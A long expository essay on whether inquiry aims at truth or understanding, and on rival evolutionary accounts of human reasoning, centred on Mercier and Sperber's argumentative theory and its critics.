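The ideal gas law is exactly true only of a gas whose molecules take up no room and do not attract one another, and no such gas exists. The error is small when the gas is thin. For 44 grams of carbon dioxide at 27°C in a 24.6-litre container, the law gives a pressure of 1.00 atmospheres. The van der Waals equation, which allows for the size and attraction of the molecules, gives about 0.996. For the same gas in a one-litre container, the law gives 24.6 atmospheres and the van der Waals equation about 22.1, so the law's figure is about 11 per cent too high.

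Elgin thinks such idealisations are part of scientific understanding, and not only steps towards it. She also describes people who believe a falsehood outright and still understand something. A seven-year-old who thinks humans descended from apes is not strictly right, because humans and the other great apes descended from a common ancestor. But the child understands evolution better than someone who thinks humans did not evolve. Copernicus thought the earth travels round the sun in a circle. Kepler later showed that the orbit is an ellipse, but Copernicus's theory was still a major advance in understanding.

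Understanding requires some truth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that otherwise a drug-induced delusion could count as understanding so long as it was coherent. It would also be hard to explain why a student with a bad mark says "I thought I understood this" and not "I understood it, but wrongly". Elgin herself requires understanding to be "grounded in fact", so she and defenders of truth disagree about how much falsehood it can contain.

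### Pritchard's defence of truth

Pritchard agrees with Elgin that good inquiry aims at understanding, but as a veritist he still treats truth as the one fundamental good. He replies that scientists who use the gas law don't believe the law itself, only that it is a useful tool for understanding actual gases, and that belief is true. A scientist who took the law literally would understand gases less well.

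This answer is incomplete, because the true claim that the law is useful does not explain why heating a sealed can raises the pressure inside. Another truth explains it. In a thin gas, the size and attraction of the molecules make almost no difference, so the pressure depends on how many there are and how fast they move. The false law is a compact way of using this truth. Someone who understands gases also knows roughly when the law will go wrong, as it does for the squeezed carbon dioxide. So the example does not show that understanding rests on falsehood in a way that should trouble a veritist.

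Copernicus is a harder case because he believed in his circles. Pritchard allows that people can understand a subject despite false beliefs about it, but only if those beliefs are peripheral, and the shape of the earth's orbit was central to Copernicus's theory. A veritist could give a better answer by separating what was true in the theory from what was false. Planets sometimes appear to move backwards against the stars, and Copernicus correctly explained this by the earth's motion, since a faster planet overtakes a slower one. That explanation accounts for much of the advance. This answer preserves the link between understanding and truth, though Pritchard would have to accept that central beliefs can be partly false.

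Pritchard answers the objection about trivial truths by arguing that even if truth is the only fundamental good, truths need not be equally good, and people need not collect as many as possible. Nobody would say that someone who spent her days adding two to numbers loved the truth. One statement of fundamental physics can put a thinker in closer "cognitive contact with reality" than a long list of trivia can. Pritchard doubts that anyone can measure this contact, and suggests looking instead at how an intellectually virtuous person inquires. Such a person wants the truth, and for that reason pursues important truths and tries to understand them. He therefore sees no conflict between veritism and the view that understanding is the goal.

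Pritchard's objection to a simpler defence of veritism creates a difficulty here. Some veritists say that only interesting truths matter. Pritchard replies that if being interesting is a further intellectual good, truth is no longer the only fundamental one, and if it is a practical good, the list of trivia is still better from a purely intellectual point of view. The same question arises about contact with reality. The number of blades of grass on a lawn is as real as gravity, and a statement of it can be as true as the law of gravitation. The law is worth more because it explains so much else, which is to say that it helps people to understand. Pritchard's appeal to a virtuous inquirer doesn't settle the matter, because someone who valued truth and understanding separately would make the same choices.

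Pritchard therefore shows that someone can value truth and still make understanding the goal of inquiry, but he does not show that truth is the only fundamental good. *In Defence of Veritism* (Pritchard, 2021) acknowledges that philosophers once took that view for granted. Some current critics of the view think there are several fundamental goods, and they can explain the preference for physics over trivia more simply, by saying that understanding is one of them.

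### Rival accounts of what inquiry aims at

Some inquiries don't require understanding. In his 2016 paper, Pritchard describes a police constable who has to find out whether the animal in a zoo's zebra enclosure is a zebra or a cleverly disguised mule. If a trusted informant tells her that it is a zebra, she can close the case without needing an explanation. Pritchard concluded there that properly closing an inquiry always requires knowledge, but that people who ask why something is so need the kind of knowledge that brings understanding. In his later work, he distinguishes the point at which someone may stop inquiring from the goal of the inquiry. Even with that distinction, the constable seems to have achieved her goal once she knows that the animal is a zebra.

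Christoph Kelp handles such cases by distinguishing two kinds of inquiry. When people inquire into a particular question, as the constable does, he thinks they aim to know the answer. When they inquire into a phenomenon, as a scientist studying the tides does, they aim to understand it, which Kelp explains as having well-connected knowledge of it. The distinction is not always clear. "Why are there tides?" is a single question, and the expert answered it, but the woman still had reason to keep inquiring. Kelp could say that she was really inquiring into the tides as a phenomenon, although this was not clear from her question.

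Hu (2023), in *A defense of the veritist account of the goal of inquiry*, examines two of Kelp's arguments that inquiry aims at knowledge rather than mere true belief. In one, a buyer hires a geologist to find out whether a mine still contains diamonds. Her team brings her stones that pass every available test, so she concludes that it does and flies home. The stones are fakes planted by the seller, but the mine has real diamonds in a hidden corner. Her belief is true and she has good evidence for it. Kelp points out that the buyer, who has learned about the fakes, could still tell her to get back to work, and infers that she has not reached the goal of her inquiry.

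Hu changes the story so that the stones are real and the seller has invented the news about fakes to keep buyers away. Now the geologist knows the mine contains diamonds, but a buyer who has heard the news could still send her back. Hu concludes that she has to return because she owes her employer convincing evidence, whatever the aim of inquiry is.

Kelp's other argument concerns a prison warder who is trying to find out whether any inmate has drugs. The warder finds white powder under a bed and the inmate confesses, so the warder believes that someone has drugs. His belief is true, but only because a different inmate has some. Later he discovers that the powder is not a drug and the confession was false. Kelp says that this discovery is progress, so the warder's earlier belief, although true and well supported, cannot have been the goal. Hu replies that the warder is no closer to knowing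 that someone has drugs, because he has just lost his evidence for it. On Hu's account, the warder also wanted the truth about whether his evidence was any good, and he now has it.

On this view, inquiry aims at a connected set of true beliefs, which sounds more like understanding. But seeing why one should believe something differs from seeing why it is so. Footprints under a window can show that a burglar was there without explaining why he came.

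In *The Aim of Inquiry*, Archer (2021) rejects knowledge and belief as the aim and proposes that people who inquire into a question aim to improve their epistemic standing on it. On this view, it makes sense for the woman to go on asking about the tides although she already knows the answer. Archer therefore rejects Dennis Whitcomb's rule that people should not inquire into what they already know, and Jane Friedman's rule that they should not inquire into a question once they believe a complete answer to it. His account fits many cases because even a tiny improvement meets the aim. For the same reason, it provides no point at which to stop, since further improvement is nearly always possible.

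Friedman has questioned whether inquiry has a single aim, as the title of Friedman (2024), *The aim of inquiry?*, suggests. Her doubt is easy to share because inquiries vary so much. Friedman, *The Epistemic and the Zetetic*, gives examples that include wanting to know where one's keys are and wanting to know how life began. Friedman (2024), *inquiry in epistemology*, describes an ordinary morning on which someone looks at the clock, checks a second pantry for tea and considers whether there is time for a run. Finding the tea requires little understanding, but a person who wants to know how life began would hardly be content with a one-word answer from an expert.

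Philosophy may be an inquiry of the explanatory kind. In "Understanding Philosophy" (*Inquiry*, listed by PhilPapers under 2026), Michael Hannon and James Nguyen argue that philosophers primarily seek understanding rather than true answers. This would make the lack of agreement in philosophy less embarrassing. The University of Leeds' *What is the point of philosophy?* presents a similar view, "equilibrism", on which philosophers develop several workable theories with no hope of finding out which is true. They come to grasp each theory's strengths and weaknesses and the ideas that motivate it. Equilibrists describe this as understanding the phenomenon without needing the truth about it. A veritist could reply that philosophers who study free will this way have learned many truths about theories of free will but don't yet understand free will.

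### From inquiry to reasoning

Most of these arguments are about when someone should stop asking questions or what is worth having at the end. They do not automatically apply to the reasoning people do along the way. Someone could value understanding above everything else and still want only the right total when adding up a restaurant bill.

The arguments do apply when people reason in order to explain something. Suppose a student has known for years, because her teacher told her, that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. One day she draws a line through the top corner, parallel to the base. The angles on either side of that corner, between the new line and the triangle's sides, are equal to the two angles at the base. Together with the angle at the top they form a straight line, which is 180 degrees. She ends with the belief she started with and may be no more confident of it,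 but now she sees why it is true. (A proof that a computer has checked and nobody can follow would give her the confidence without the explanation.)

It seems natural to say that she reasoned in order to understand. A second teacher's assurance would not have satisfied her, and neither would measuring a hundred triangles with a protractor. Someone who thinks that all reasoning aims at truth could point out that she learned new truths about how the angles are related, but she wanted those truths because they explain the one she already knew.

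Understanding does not seem to be the constitutive aim of all reasoning. When Winifred concludes that she can't buy gin because it is Sunday, her reasoning is good even if she has no idea why the shops don't sell liquor on Sundays. Reasoning can also be bad even when it seems to produce understanding. A conspiracy theorist may have an explanation for every detail of an event and feel that he understands it completely. If he has reasoned badly, it is because his evidence does not support his conclusions. A standard of understanding could explain his failure only if understanding itself required truth or good evidence.

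If understanding requires truth, Vermaire's objection to the view that the final step of reasoning aims at truth also applies to the view that it aims at understanding. The woman who is curious about the tides cannot conclude that the sea bulges on the far side of the earth on the grounds that believing this would help her understand them. To think that it would help, she must already think that the sea bulges there. A physicist can adopt the ideal gas law as a means to understanding without believing it, but she is then choosing an assumption to reason from, not concluding that the law is true.

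## The view that reasoning evolved for exchanging arguments

Vermaire's objection is about what people are trying to do when they draw a conclusion, so it does not apply to a theory about why the ability to reason evolved. Mercier and Sperber think reasoning evolved mainly because exchanging arguments made communication more reliable, which benefited both speakers and listeners. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published their 2011 paper with 24 comments from other researchers and a reply. Most of the objections below come from those comments.

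### Why speakers need arguments

Communication lasts only if both senders and receivers gain from it. If receivers lost by attending to signals, they would stop, and senders would have no reason to send any. Senders can often gain by misleading receivers, which threatens this arrangement. Some signals are reliable because they are hard to fake. Only a strong deer can carry large antlers, and nobody can falsely say "I am not mute." But most of what people say, such as that a river is safe to cross, sounds the same whether true or false.

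Listeners therefore have to screen what they hear. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic vigilance* that people have a set of mental abilities for doing this. The main reason to screen is that speakers sometimes do best by lying, because their interests rarely match their listeners' exactly. Honest mistakes alone might not justify the effort.

Mercier and Sperber describe two main ways of screening messages. One is to judge the speaker. Three-year-olds already show some tendency to trust competent people more than incompetent ones, and between three and six children learn to distrust people who mean harm. The other is to check whether the message fits with what the listener already believes. If it doesn't, she can reject it, which is safe but may lose useful information, or accept it and revise her earlier beliefs.

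A speaker who expects to be disbelieved can try to show that he is an authority, for example by mentioning that he is a doctor. If he can't, he can give the listener an argument. He starts from something she already accepts, or will take on trust, and shows that it would be inconsistent to accept this and reject his conclusion. She can then decide whether the argument is any good.

In *The Argumentative Theory*, a 2016 review, Mercier gives the example of a couple, Sarah and Martin. Sarah is planning to take subway line A. She may ignore Martin if he tells her only that she should take line B, but she will probably change her plan if he adds that line A wasn't working this morning. She still has to trust him about what he saw, but she doesn't have to trust his advice, because she can see for herself that a broken line is no use to her. Martin gets his message across, and Sarah gets information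 she might otherwise have rejected.

### Intuitions about reasons

According to dual-process theory, deliberate reasoning is a separate kind of thinking that can correct fast intuitions. Mercier and Sperber think that reasoning itself depends on intuition. They argue that people have intuitions about whether one statement is a good reason to accept another, just as they recognise faces and guess what others are thinking without knowing how.

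Their example is Descartes's argument "I think, therefore I am." Most people believe that they exist and have never looked for a reason to believe it. If they looked for one, Descartes's argument would probably convince them, because it seems obvious that nobody could think without existing. It is much less obvious why the argument is good, and philosophers still disagree about that. So people can be sure that a premise supports a conclusion without being able to say why it does.

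Each step of a longer argument relies on an intuition of this kind. When the student in the last section proved that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, she had to see at each step that the next statement followed. She put the steps together consciously, but she had no further argument to show that each one was sound. Boghossian's claim that drawing a conclusion requires taking one's premises to support it may describe the same thing from the thinker's point of view.

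This mechanism deals only with the relation between reasons and conclusions. But because people can have reasons for beliefs about anything, it can seem like an all-purpose intelligence.

Khlentzos and Stevenson, two of the commentators, asked how such a mechanism could construct arguments, since intuitions come without any record of how the mind reached them. Mercier and Sperber conceded that they had not yet worked this out. The gap does not refute their claim about what reasoning is for, because biologists can often establish a trait's function before they know how the trait works.

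### Producing arguments and judging them

Sarah and Martin also disagree about where to live. She prefers a flat in Soho and he prefers one in Brooklyn. Martin says Brooklyn would shorten his commute. Sarah answers that it would lengthen hers. Martin replies that she commutes only twice a week, while he commutes every weekday.

Suppose living in Brooklyn would take half an hour off each of his journeys and add half an hour to each of hers. He would save five hours a week and she would lose two. Sarah can accept this and still want the Soho flat because it is larger, but she now knows that they would spend three more hours a week travelling, between them, than if they lived in Brooklyn.

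Martin looked only for points in favour of Brooklyn, as one would expect of someone trying to persuade. He also began with an obviously weak argument. Mercier calls this laziness and thinks it makes sense. Sarah could have objected instead that her commute had been the longer one for years, or that she would have to travel at rush hour. Preparing answers to every possible objection would have taken Martin more effort than waiting to hear which one she raised.

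When Sarah is listening instead of arguing, she needs to tell good arguments from bad ones. If she accepted bad arguments, Martin could talk her into anything, and if she rejected good ones, she might end up in the wrong flat. Mercier therefore expects people to be biased and lazy when they produce arguments, but demanding and fairly objective when they evaluate other people's.

This could be an efficient way to divide the work. Each person looks for the advantages of one option, often the one he or she knows more about, and the other person checks them. Neither has to investigate both sides thoroughly. But it works only if the two people disagree, can recognise a good argument and share some interest in getting the answer right. If both had wanted Brooklyn from the start, they might have collected weak arguments for it and become more confident.

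Mercier and Sperber cite a 1979 experiment by Petty and Cacioppo as evidence that people can judge arguments well. Students heard arguments for making undergraduates take a comprehensive exam in their final year. The strong arguments included data showing that graduate schools preferred applicants who had passed one. In a weak argument, a graduate student said that undergraduates should take such exams because graduate students had to. Students who would have to take the exam themselves were much more influenced by the strong arguments than by the weak ones.

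Uleman and colleagues objected that this evidence is circular, because the researchers had chosen arguments that people in an earlier test found strong or weak. Mercier and Sperber answered that the strong arguments really did give more support. For example, figures showing that graduates of schools with the exam earn more are a better reason to introduce it than the fact that exams go back to the ancient Greeks. The reply seems right, though examples this clear do not show how well people judge closer cases. Mercier also reports that three-year-olds were more likely to believe someone who said a dog had gone a certain way "because I've seen him go in this direction" than someone whose only reason was that the dog had gone that way.

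It is less certain that people are fair to arguments against their own opinions. In 2011 Mercier and Sperber wrote that people could judge arguments without bias "provided they have no particular axe to grind", but accepted that people defending an opinion tend to treat opposing arguments as things to rebut. Another commentator, Johnson, pointed out that this should be true of scientists too. Mercier and Sperber agreed that they might have shown this bias in arguing for their own theory, and reported that the 24 comments had not led them to revise it in any major way.

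By 2016 Mercier had gone further, claiming that people can recognise strong arguments even against their own views. He cites an experiment in which people who had answered short mathematical puzzles wrongly then read an argument for the right answer. Those who had been very confident were as likely to change their minds as those who had been less confident. But political opinions seem harder to change, and people sometimes hold them more firmly after reading an argument against them. Mercier argues that they judge the argument fairly but then think of objections that nobody is there to answer.

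This may be true, but it makes the theory hard to test. The theory can explain why people accept a good argument (they evaluated it well) and also why they reject one (they started producing arguments of their own). To separate evaluation from production, researchers would have to measure how strong people think an argument is before they have time to think of replies. Mercier himself lists as an open question whether earlier beliefs bias people's judgment at the moment they read or hear an argument.

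### Predictions and possible refutations

In their 2011 paper, Mercier and Sperber made these main predictions:

- People should be good at producing and evaluating arguments, and should reason best in discussions with people who disagree with them.
- When people produce arguments, they should favour their own side. This myside bias should also make them good at finding faults in claims they oppose.
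- Listeners who only want to be well informed should not show the same bias.
- People who reason alone about one of their opinions should mostly look for support for it, in case somebody challenges them.
- When people have only weak intuitions about a decision, reasoning should lead them to the option that is easiest to justify, even if it is not the best one.

For the last prediction, Mercier and Sperber cite an experiment in which people chose between two chocolates. One was shaped like a cockroach, weighed two ounces and cost two dollars. The other was shaped like a heart, weighed half an ounce and cost 50 cents. Sixty-eight per cent chose the cockroach, although 54 per cent thought they would enjoy the heart more. Size and price are easy to give as reasons, whereas disgust at a chocolate's shape seems silly. Mercier and Sperber call the choice a mistake, but the philosophers Godfrey-Smith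 and Yegnashankaran replied that ancestors who chose more food would have done better.

Another example avoids this difficulty. People choose between a cheap beer and a better, more expensive one. If the experimenter adds a third beer that costs even more than the better one but is no better, more people choose the better one. The third beer should make no difference, because nobody has a reason to buy it, but it gives people an argument for their choice. Connolly and Reb reported that this kind of effect grows when people have to justify their choices to others, as Mercier and Sperber would expect. But it disappeared when the experimenters first got people to think about regret, which Connolly and Reb interpret as making people justify the choice to themselves.

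Mercier and Sperber replied that avoiding regret need not involve reasoning as they define it. They are right about a vague feeling of unease, but someone who asks whether she could defend a choice to herself tomorrow does seem to be weighing reasons, and doing so helped in this experiment.

Mercier and Sperber also said what would count against their theory. It would fail from the outset if people were bad at arguing. They would consider it false if reasoning lacked the features they predicted, and even more so if its main features fitted another function. Evidence that people could easily set aside their myside bias would also count against it. Narvaez complained that most of the research had tested Western college students. Mercier and Sperber answered that a culture whose members could not reason or would not argue would be a "deadly blow" to the theory, but that nobody had reported one.

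One of their tests is confusing because they predict that true myside bias will occur only in argumentative situations, but also say that finding it only in argumentative settings would be evidence against them. Both statements can be right only if someone preparing alone to defend an opinion counts as being in an argumentative situation. Almost any opinion might need defending one day, so this prediction rules out very little.

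They also admit that most of their predictions follow from other theories too. They claim that their theory gives a single explanation for all these tendencies, while other theories mostly treat them as separate faults. That is an advantage, but the evidence favours their theory over a rival only where the two predict different things.

### Justifying oneself to others

In their 2017 book, *The Enigma of Reason*, Mercier and Sperber gave reasoning a second social function, which is to justify one's actions to others. According to Philosophy Now's review of the book, they argue that people need to explain their actions so that others will trust and cooperate with them. On his website, Mercier now describes the main functions of reason as producing and evaluating arguments and justifications. The 2011 paper had already discussed people who prepare to defend their decisions, but it treated this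 as a use of the ability to argue.

Suppose Winifred arrives at the dinner party without any gin and explains that the shops don't sell it on Sundays. She is showing that she is neither mean nor forgetful, so that her host will rely on her again. She isn't trying to persuade her host to do anything.

People can invent excuses, so justifications raise the same problem of honesty as other messages. In his review of *The Enigma of Reason*, Stafford (2017) says the book's key insight is that people who give reasons commit themselves to them and stake their reputations on them. If Winifred's host learns that the shops were selling gin after all, Winifred will look worse than if she had said nothing. She will also find it hard to complain when a guest of her own offers the same excuse. This commitment makes justifications more informative, though people can still give false ones that nobody is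 likely to check.

In *Précis of The Enigma of Reason*, Mercier and Sperber (2019) say that the book begins with two puzzles: if reason is as powerful and useful as many scholars have thought, why do only humans have it, and why do they so often use it badly? Their answer to both is that reason is a specialised ability, useful to a species whose members depend heavily on what others tell them and on whom they can trust.

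### Truth and persuasion

In the summary of their 2011 paper, Mercier and Sperber wrote that skilled arguers are "not after the truth but after arguments supporting their views". Several commentators concluded that the theory left no place for truth. Sternberg imagined two people arguing about a threat, such as a bear. The one who argues well that there is no danger is killed. Sternberg thought evolution must therefore have favoured people who reached true conclusions over those who were merely persuasive.

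He is right that mistakes about bears are dangerous, but this is also a reason to be careful about whom to believe. Mercier and Sperber replied that they had written more about speakers than listeners because there was more research on speakers. A speaker may argue for whatever suits him, but arguments can keep persuading people only if they help listeners on the whole. Similarly, greengrocers want to make money, but customers who inspect the fruit make it hard to sell bad apples.

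The benefit need only hold on average, so a speaker can still deceive a listener, and an honest discussion can still end in error. For example, Mercier and Sperber think the geologists who argued against Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift in the early twentieth century reasoned well from what scientists knew at the time.

Opfer and Sloutsky raised the harder problem of why speakers would have evolved to give reasons, when emotional appeals take less effort than careful arguments and may persuade people more easily. They also cited a study in which children with mistaken ideas about science were more confident and more persuasive than children who reasoned better. Mercier and Sperber answered that emotional appeals work only if listeners give in to them, and that listeners who want to be well informed do better to resist. This explains why people might have evolved some resistance,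 but it doesn't show whether they have enough to make good arguments worth the extra effort.

Dessalles objected that better shared knowledge helps the group, whereas natural selection favours traits that help individuals. He proposed that people argue to show how good they are at detecting lies. Mercier and Sperber replied that in their theory, too, the benefits go to individuals. For example, Martin argues for the Brooklyn flat because he wants to live there, and Sarah listens because she would have to live there too.

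### Whether people argue well enough

Harrell and Wolfe questioned whether most people can argue well without training. Wolfe cited studies of college students by Anne Britt and colleagues. Only about 35 per cent of the students could identify the main claims and reasons in an argument, 37 per cent failed to reject unsupported arguments, and 65 per cent wrote essays that gave no reasons for their claims.

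Mercier and Sperber compared these tasks to grammar exercises. People can speak a language fluently without being able to say what a verb is, and they can argue without being able to label the parts of an argument. The comparison fits the first of Britt's results well but the essays less well. According to Mercier and Sperber's theory, people evolved to give reasons, yet most of these students gave none. They would say that writing an essay is not a basic skill, since nobody is there to ask the writer for a reason.

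Wolfe also doubted a central claim of the theory, that myside bias evolved to help people persuade others. In his experiments, readers found essays more convincing when the writer mentioned the other side's arguments and answered them, so ignoring the other side seems to make people less persuasive. He also found that students wrote one-sided essays just as often when they had to defend a position they disagreed with, which suggests that they were following a mistaken idea of what makes a good argument.

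Mercier and Sperber pointed out that the experimenters had given these students arguments, so they never had to search for reasons against their own opinions. They also accepted that writers can learn to be less one-sided. Mercier's account of laziness answers Wolfe better. In conversation, Martin can wait for Sarah's objection and then deal with it, so he can reach the same argument as a careful essayist with less effort. Writers and people giving speeches don't have this advantage, and if Mercier is right, they are using an ability that evolved for a different situation.

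Kuhn thought that Mercier and Sperber paid too much attention to what people usually do and too little to what they could learn to do. She and her colleagues had young people debate serious issues over several months. The participants' individual essays on new topics then dealt with both sides more often than essays by a comparison group at the same school. Mercier accepted in a 2016 review that the benefits of arguing can carry over, to some extent, to when people reason alone.

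### Reasoning in private

If people can learn to reason better alone by arguing with others, perhaps private reasoning has become a function in its own right. Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran suggested a view, based on the work of the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, in which reasoning is like a conversation people have learned to hold with themselves, but its function is to reach new conclusions. Mercier and Sperber asked why an ability with that function would take the form of a conversation, when computer programs that reasoned alone did not. The resemblance to conversation is weak evidence for Mercier and Sperber's theory, because it might exist only because people learn to reason by talking.

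Evans accepted that reasoning may have begun as argument but thought that people now use it to imagine the consequences of their actions. He pointed out that politicians have not used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, presumably because they could foresee the result. Mercier and Sperber answered that this kind of foresight may depend on imagination rather than reasoning.

Other commentators cited evidence that people try to be logical even when nobody is arguing with them. De Neys reported that people take longer over problems in which logic conflicts with what they find believable, though they often still get the answer wrong. Mercier and Sperber thought it more significant that most people failed than that they tried, since the experimenters had told them to try.

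Mercier restated the theory in his 2025 entry for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. He describes reasoning as an intuitive mechanism that finds and evaluates reasons in a social context "well, quickly, effortlessly", and largely unconsciously, but does poorly at anything else. In 2011, he and Sperber had described reasoning as typically conscious, relatively effortful and relatively prone to failure. They had also said that it usually leads to good decisions, because good decisions tend to be easier to justify. The two accounts of effort are compatible if people quickly sense whether a reason is good but have to work to find several reasons and put them together. The claim that reasoning does poorly outside its social task is harder to reconcile with the earlier view that it usually helps people decide well.

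## Other accounts of why reasoning evolved

Many researchers agree with Mercier and Sperber that reasoning is a social ability but disagree with them about what made it useful. Mercier and Sperber start from the listener's problem of whom to trust, while several rival accounts start from people who already trust each other and have a shared task.

### Reasoning between partners

The philosopher Andy Norman thinks reasoning evolved to align people's intentions. *Picking Sides* (Stimmel, 2016) reports his view that other animals draw inferences but only humans give and respond to reasons. He thinks exchanging reasons allowed our ancestors to build the shared outlook that a group needs to hunt together. In his view, reasoning both helps people understand the world and brings their beliefs and desires into line with one another's.

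On Norman's account, agreement reached by exchanging reasons is a benefit in itself, even if nobody learns anything important from the exchange. Suppose two hunters can drive a deer into a gully or towards a cliff. Either plan works if both follow it, but neither works if they split up. The hunters may trust each other completely and still need to settle on a plan, which they can do by exchanging reasons. Mercier and Sperber's account of argument puts more weight on the information that a listener gains.

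Norman also objected that if reasoning served only the speaker, listeners would soon learn to ignore it. In *Collectivized Intellectualism*, Wald and Smith defend Mercier and Sperber by replying that the typical speaker in Mercier and Sperber's theory is looking for a partner, and that both sides gain when he finds one. This seems right, and it makes the two theories more similar than Norman's objection suggests.

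They differ more clearly about people who already agree. Mercier and Sperber (2019), in *Replies to Critics*, discuss twelve Quakers who campaigned against the British slave trade. All twelve opposed slavery, but they settled on ending the trade, a more realistic goal at the time than freeing every slave at once, rather than talking each other into more and more extreme demands, as one might expect. Mercier and Sperber suggest that the Quakers still disagreed about means, and that arguing helped them choose. They allow that reasons may also have kept up the group's morale, but think this effect did not shape the ability to reason, because people can raise morale without giving reasons. That answer works less well against Norman, because raising morale does not settle which plan to follow.

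Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who compares young children with apes, traces reasoning to joint planning. In *A Natural History of Human Thinking* (2014), he argues that early humans came to depend on food that nobody could get alone. They evolved the ability to form shared goals and had a motive to inform their partners honestly, because a misinformed partner was little use. Giving reasons helped partners decide how to pursue a goal they already shared.

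In Tomasello's account, speakers have their own motive for giving good reasons, because they share the consequences of the decision. For Mercier and Sperber, speakers give good reasons mainly because listeners reject bad ones. Suppose a hunt has a 60 per cent chance of success by the river and a 30 per cent chance in the hills, and a lone hunter always fails. If one hunter argues for the hills because they are closer to his camp, and wins the argument, he halves his own chance of eating. Tomasello argues that he would rather lose the argument than go hungry. But this makes myside bias harder to explain, because a hunter who will share the consequences gains little from making a one-sided case.

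Wald and Smith try to explain the bias while keeping the traditional idea that reasoning exists to improve the individual's knowledge and decisions. They think it evolved to do this in groups, and compare it to hunting in a wolf pack. Each wolf gets more food by hunting with the others, but wolves that evolved to hunt in packs may be worse at hunting alone. Similarly, one-sided reasoning may serve people badly when they are alone but help a group divide up the search for arguments, as Sarah and Martin did. Mercier and Sperber accept this benefit but do not think reasoning evolved mainly because of it.

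A group can also catch mistakes before they spread. If a speaker gets each step of an argument right 95 per cent of the time, and the mistakes are independent, ten steps in a row will be free of error only about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰). If a listener catches and corrects four mistakes out of five, the error rate per step falls from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, and all ten steps will be right about 90 per cent of the time. A listener who tends to miss the same mistakes as the speaker would help much less.

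Wald and Smith argue from the conditions in which early humans lived that the function they propose came first. They imagine that Jim has found more food than one person can harvest, and that he needs an argument to convince Sally, who doesn't know him well enough to take his word for it. They think such situations were rare among scattered groups of hunter-gatherers, whereas people had many chances to think a problem through together. In a small band whose members had known one another since childhood, Sally would usually have known whether to believe Jim. But she could trust his honesty and still doubt his judgment, since even close relatives make mistakes about where the food is.

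### Deduction as a cultural invention

The philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes also traces reasoning to dialogue, but unlike Mercier and Sperber, she limits her claim to deduction, which she attributes to culture rather than genes. She set out both differences in *The phylogeny and ontogeny of deductive reasoning* (2012). She defines deduction as reasoning that can start from premises the thinker doubts or rejects, and in which true premises would guarantee a true conclusion. "All whales are fish, and all fish have gills, so all whales have gills" is a valid deduction, although whales are not fish and have no gills. In daily life, people rarely need to reason from premises they think are false, or to insist on steps that allow no exceptions.

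Dutilh Novaes thinks that deduction grew out of the public debates of ancient Greece. Debaters grant a premise for the sake of argument to see where it leads, and they try to leave the other side no possible counterexample. *A precis of the dialogical account of deduction* (Dutilh Novaes, 2015) describes a proof as a dialogue between two imaginary characters, Prover and Skeptic. Prover asks Skeptic to grant some premises and then draws consequences from them. Skeptic can grant a premise, produce a counterexample or ask for a clearer explanation.

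The proof that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees shows how this works. Prover asks Skeptic to grant that a line through the top corner can run parallel to the base. Prover then says two of the angles at the top equal the two at the base. Skeptic may ask why, and Prover has to explain how parallel lines make equal angles with a line that crosses both. Prover wins if Skeptic can't find a counterexample at any step.

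Skeptic's requests for explanation matter because Prover could otherwise win too easily. Prover could get Skeptic to grant the basic axioms of number theory and then announce Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is true, so no counterexample exists, but nobody would understand why it is true. A good proof therefore needs steps small enough for its audience to follow. Only Prover speaks in a written proof, but Dutilh Novaes argues that the rules of proof now replace Skeptic by requiring mathematicians to make each step certain and clear before anyone objects.

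She accepts that the purpose of deduction changed when scientists adopted it to find the truth. So even if she is right about its origin, a mathematician today may not be mainly trying to persuade anyone.

Her 2020 book chapter, *The Phylogeny of Deductive Reasoning*, compares deduction to what the psychologist Cecilia Heyes calls a cognitive gadget, a way of thinking that people acquire from their culture. Writing is similar, because it relies on eyesight, memory and skilful hands, but humans did not evolve to write. In a review of *The Enigma of Reason*, Heyes accepted that reasoning as a whole suits social interaction, but suggested that social interaction during a person's life might have made it so. Sperber answered in *Cecilia Heyes on the social tuning of reason* that the two explanations are compatible, because many evolved abilities are disposed to adjust to the surroundings in which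 a person grows up.

Children's reasoning provides some evidence about how much people must be taught to reason. Mercier and Sperber say that in many societies adults seldom explain their requests to children. But when Thomas Castelain, Mercier and others studied young Maya children, they found that the children could tell some strong arguments from weak ones. This suggests that children need little teaching to judge simple arguments. It does not refute Dutilh Novaes, who says people have to learn strict deduction. Mercier and Sperber also acknowledge that a child told "I saw him go that way" about a dog may treat even this simple argument as one more fact about the dog, without seeing it as a reason for a conclusion.

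### Disputes about the mechanism

In 2018 the journal *Mind & Language* published three reviews of *The Enigma of Reason*. All three criticised Mercier and Sperber's claim that reason is a module, meaning a mental mechanism specialised for one job, like the one that recognises faces. The reviewers disagreed about the rest of the book.

*Why reason?* (Sterelny) accepted, with a few minor complaints, the argument that reasoning evolved for public purposes such as persuading and negotiating, and doubted only the psychological theory that went with it. *The enduring enigma of reason* (Dutilh Novaes, 2018) disagreed mostly about evolution, questioning whether myside bias is an adaptation and whether reasoning must have evolved by benefiting individuals rather than groups. *The enigma is not entirely dispelled* (Chater and Oaksford, 2018) agreed that reasoning is a kind of intuition, but asked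 in what sense it could be a module and how one person's rationality relates to the rationality of people interacting.

Chater and Oaksford's second question matters because a discussion can go well even if each participant argues one-sidedly. A theory therefore has to specify whether "good reasoning" describes the people or the discussion.

Mercier and Sperber replied in *Why a modular approach to reason?* that the usual objections to modules apply to the philosopher Jerry Fodor's version, not to theirs. Sterelny's position shows that the historical claim could be true even if reasoning is not a module. If people reason with general abilities such as memory and language, the need to argue could still have shaped how those abilities work together.

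Salvador Mascarenhas (2019), in *Review of Mercier and Sperber's The Enigma of Reason*, objects instead that Mercier and Sperber criticised many psychologists for failing at something those psychologists had not tried to do. One of his examples is a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The correct answer is five cents. He points out that "ten cents" comes to mind before people have considered any reason for it.

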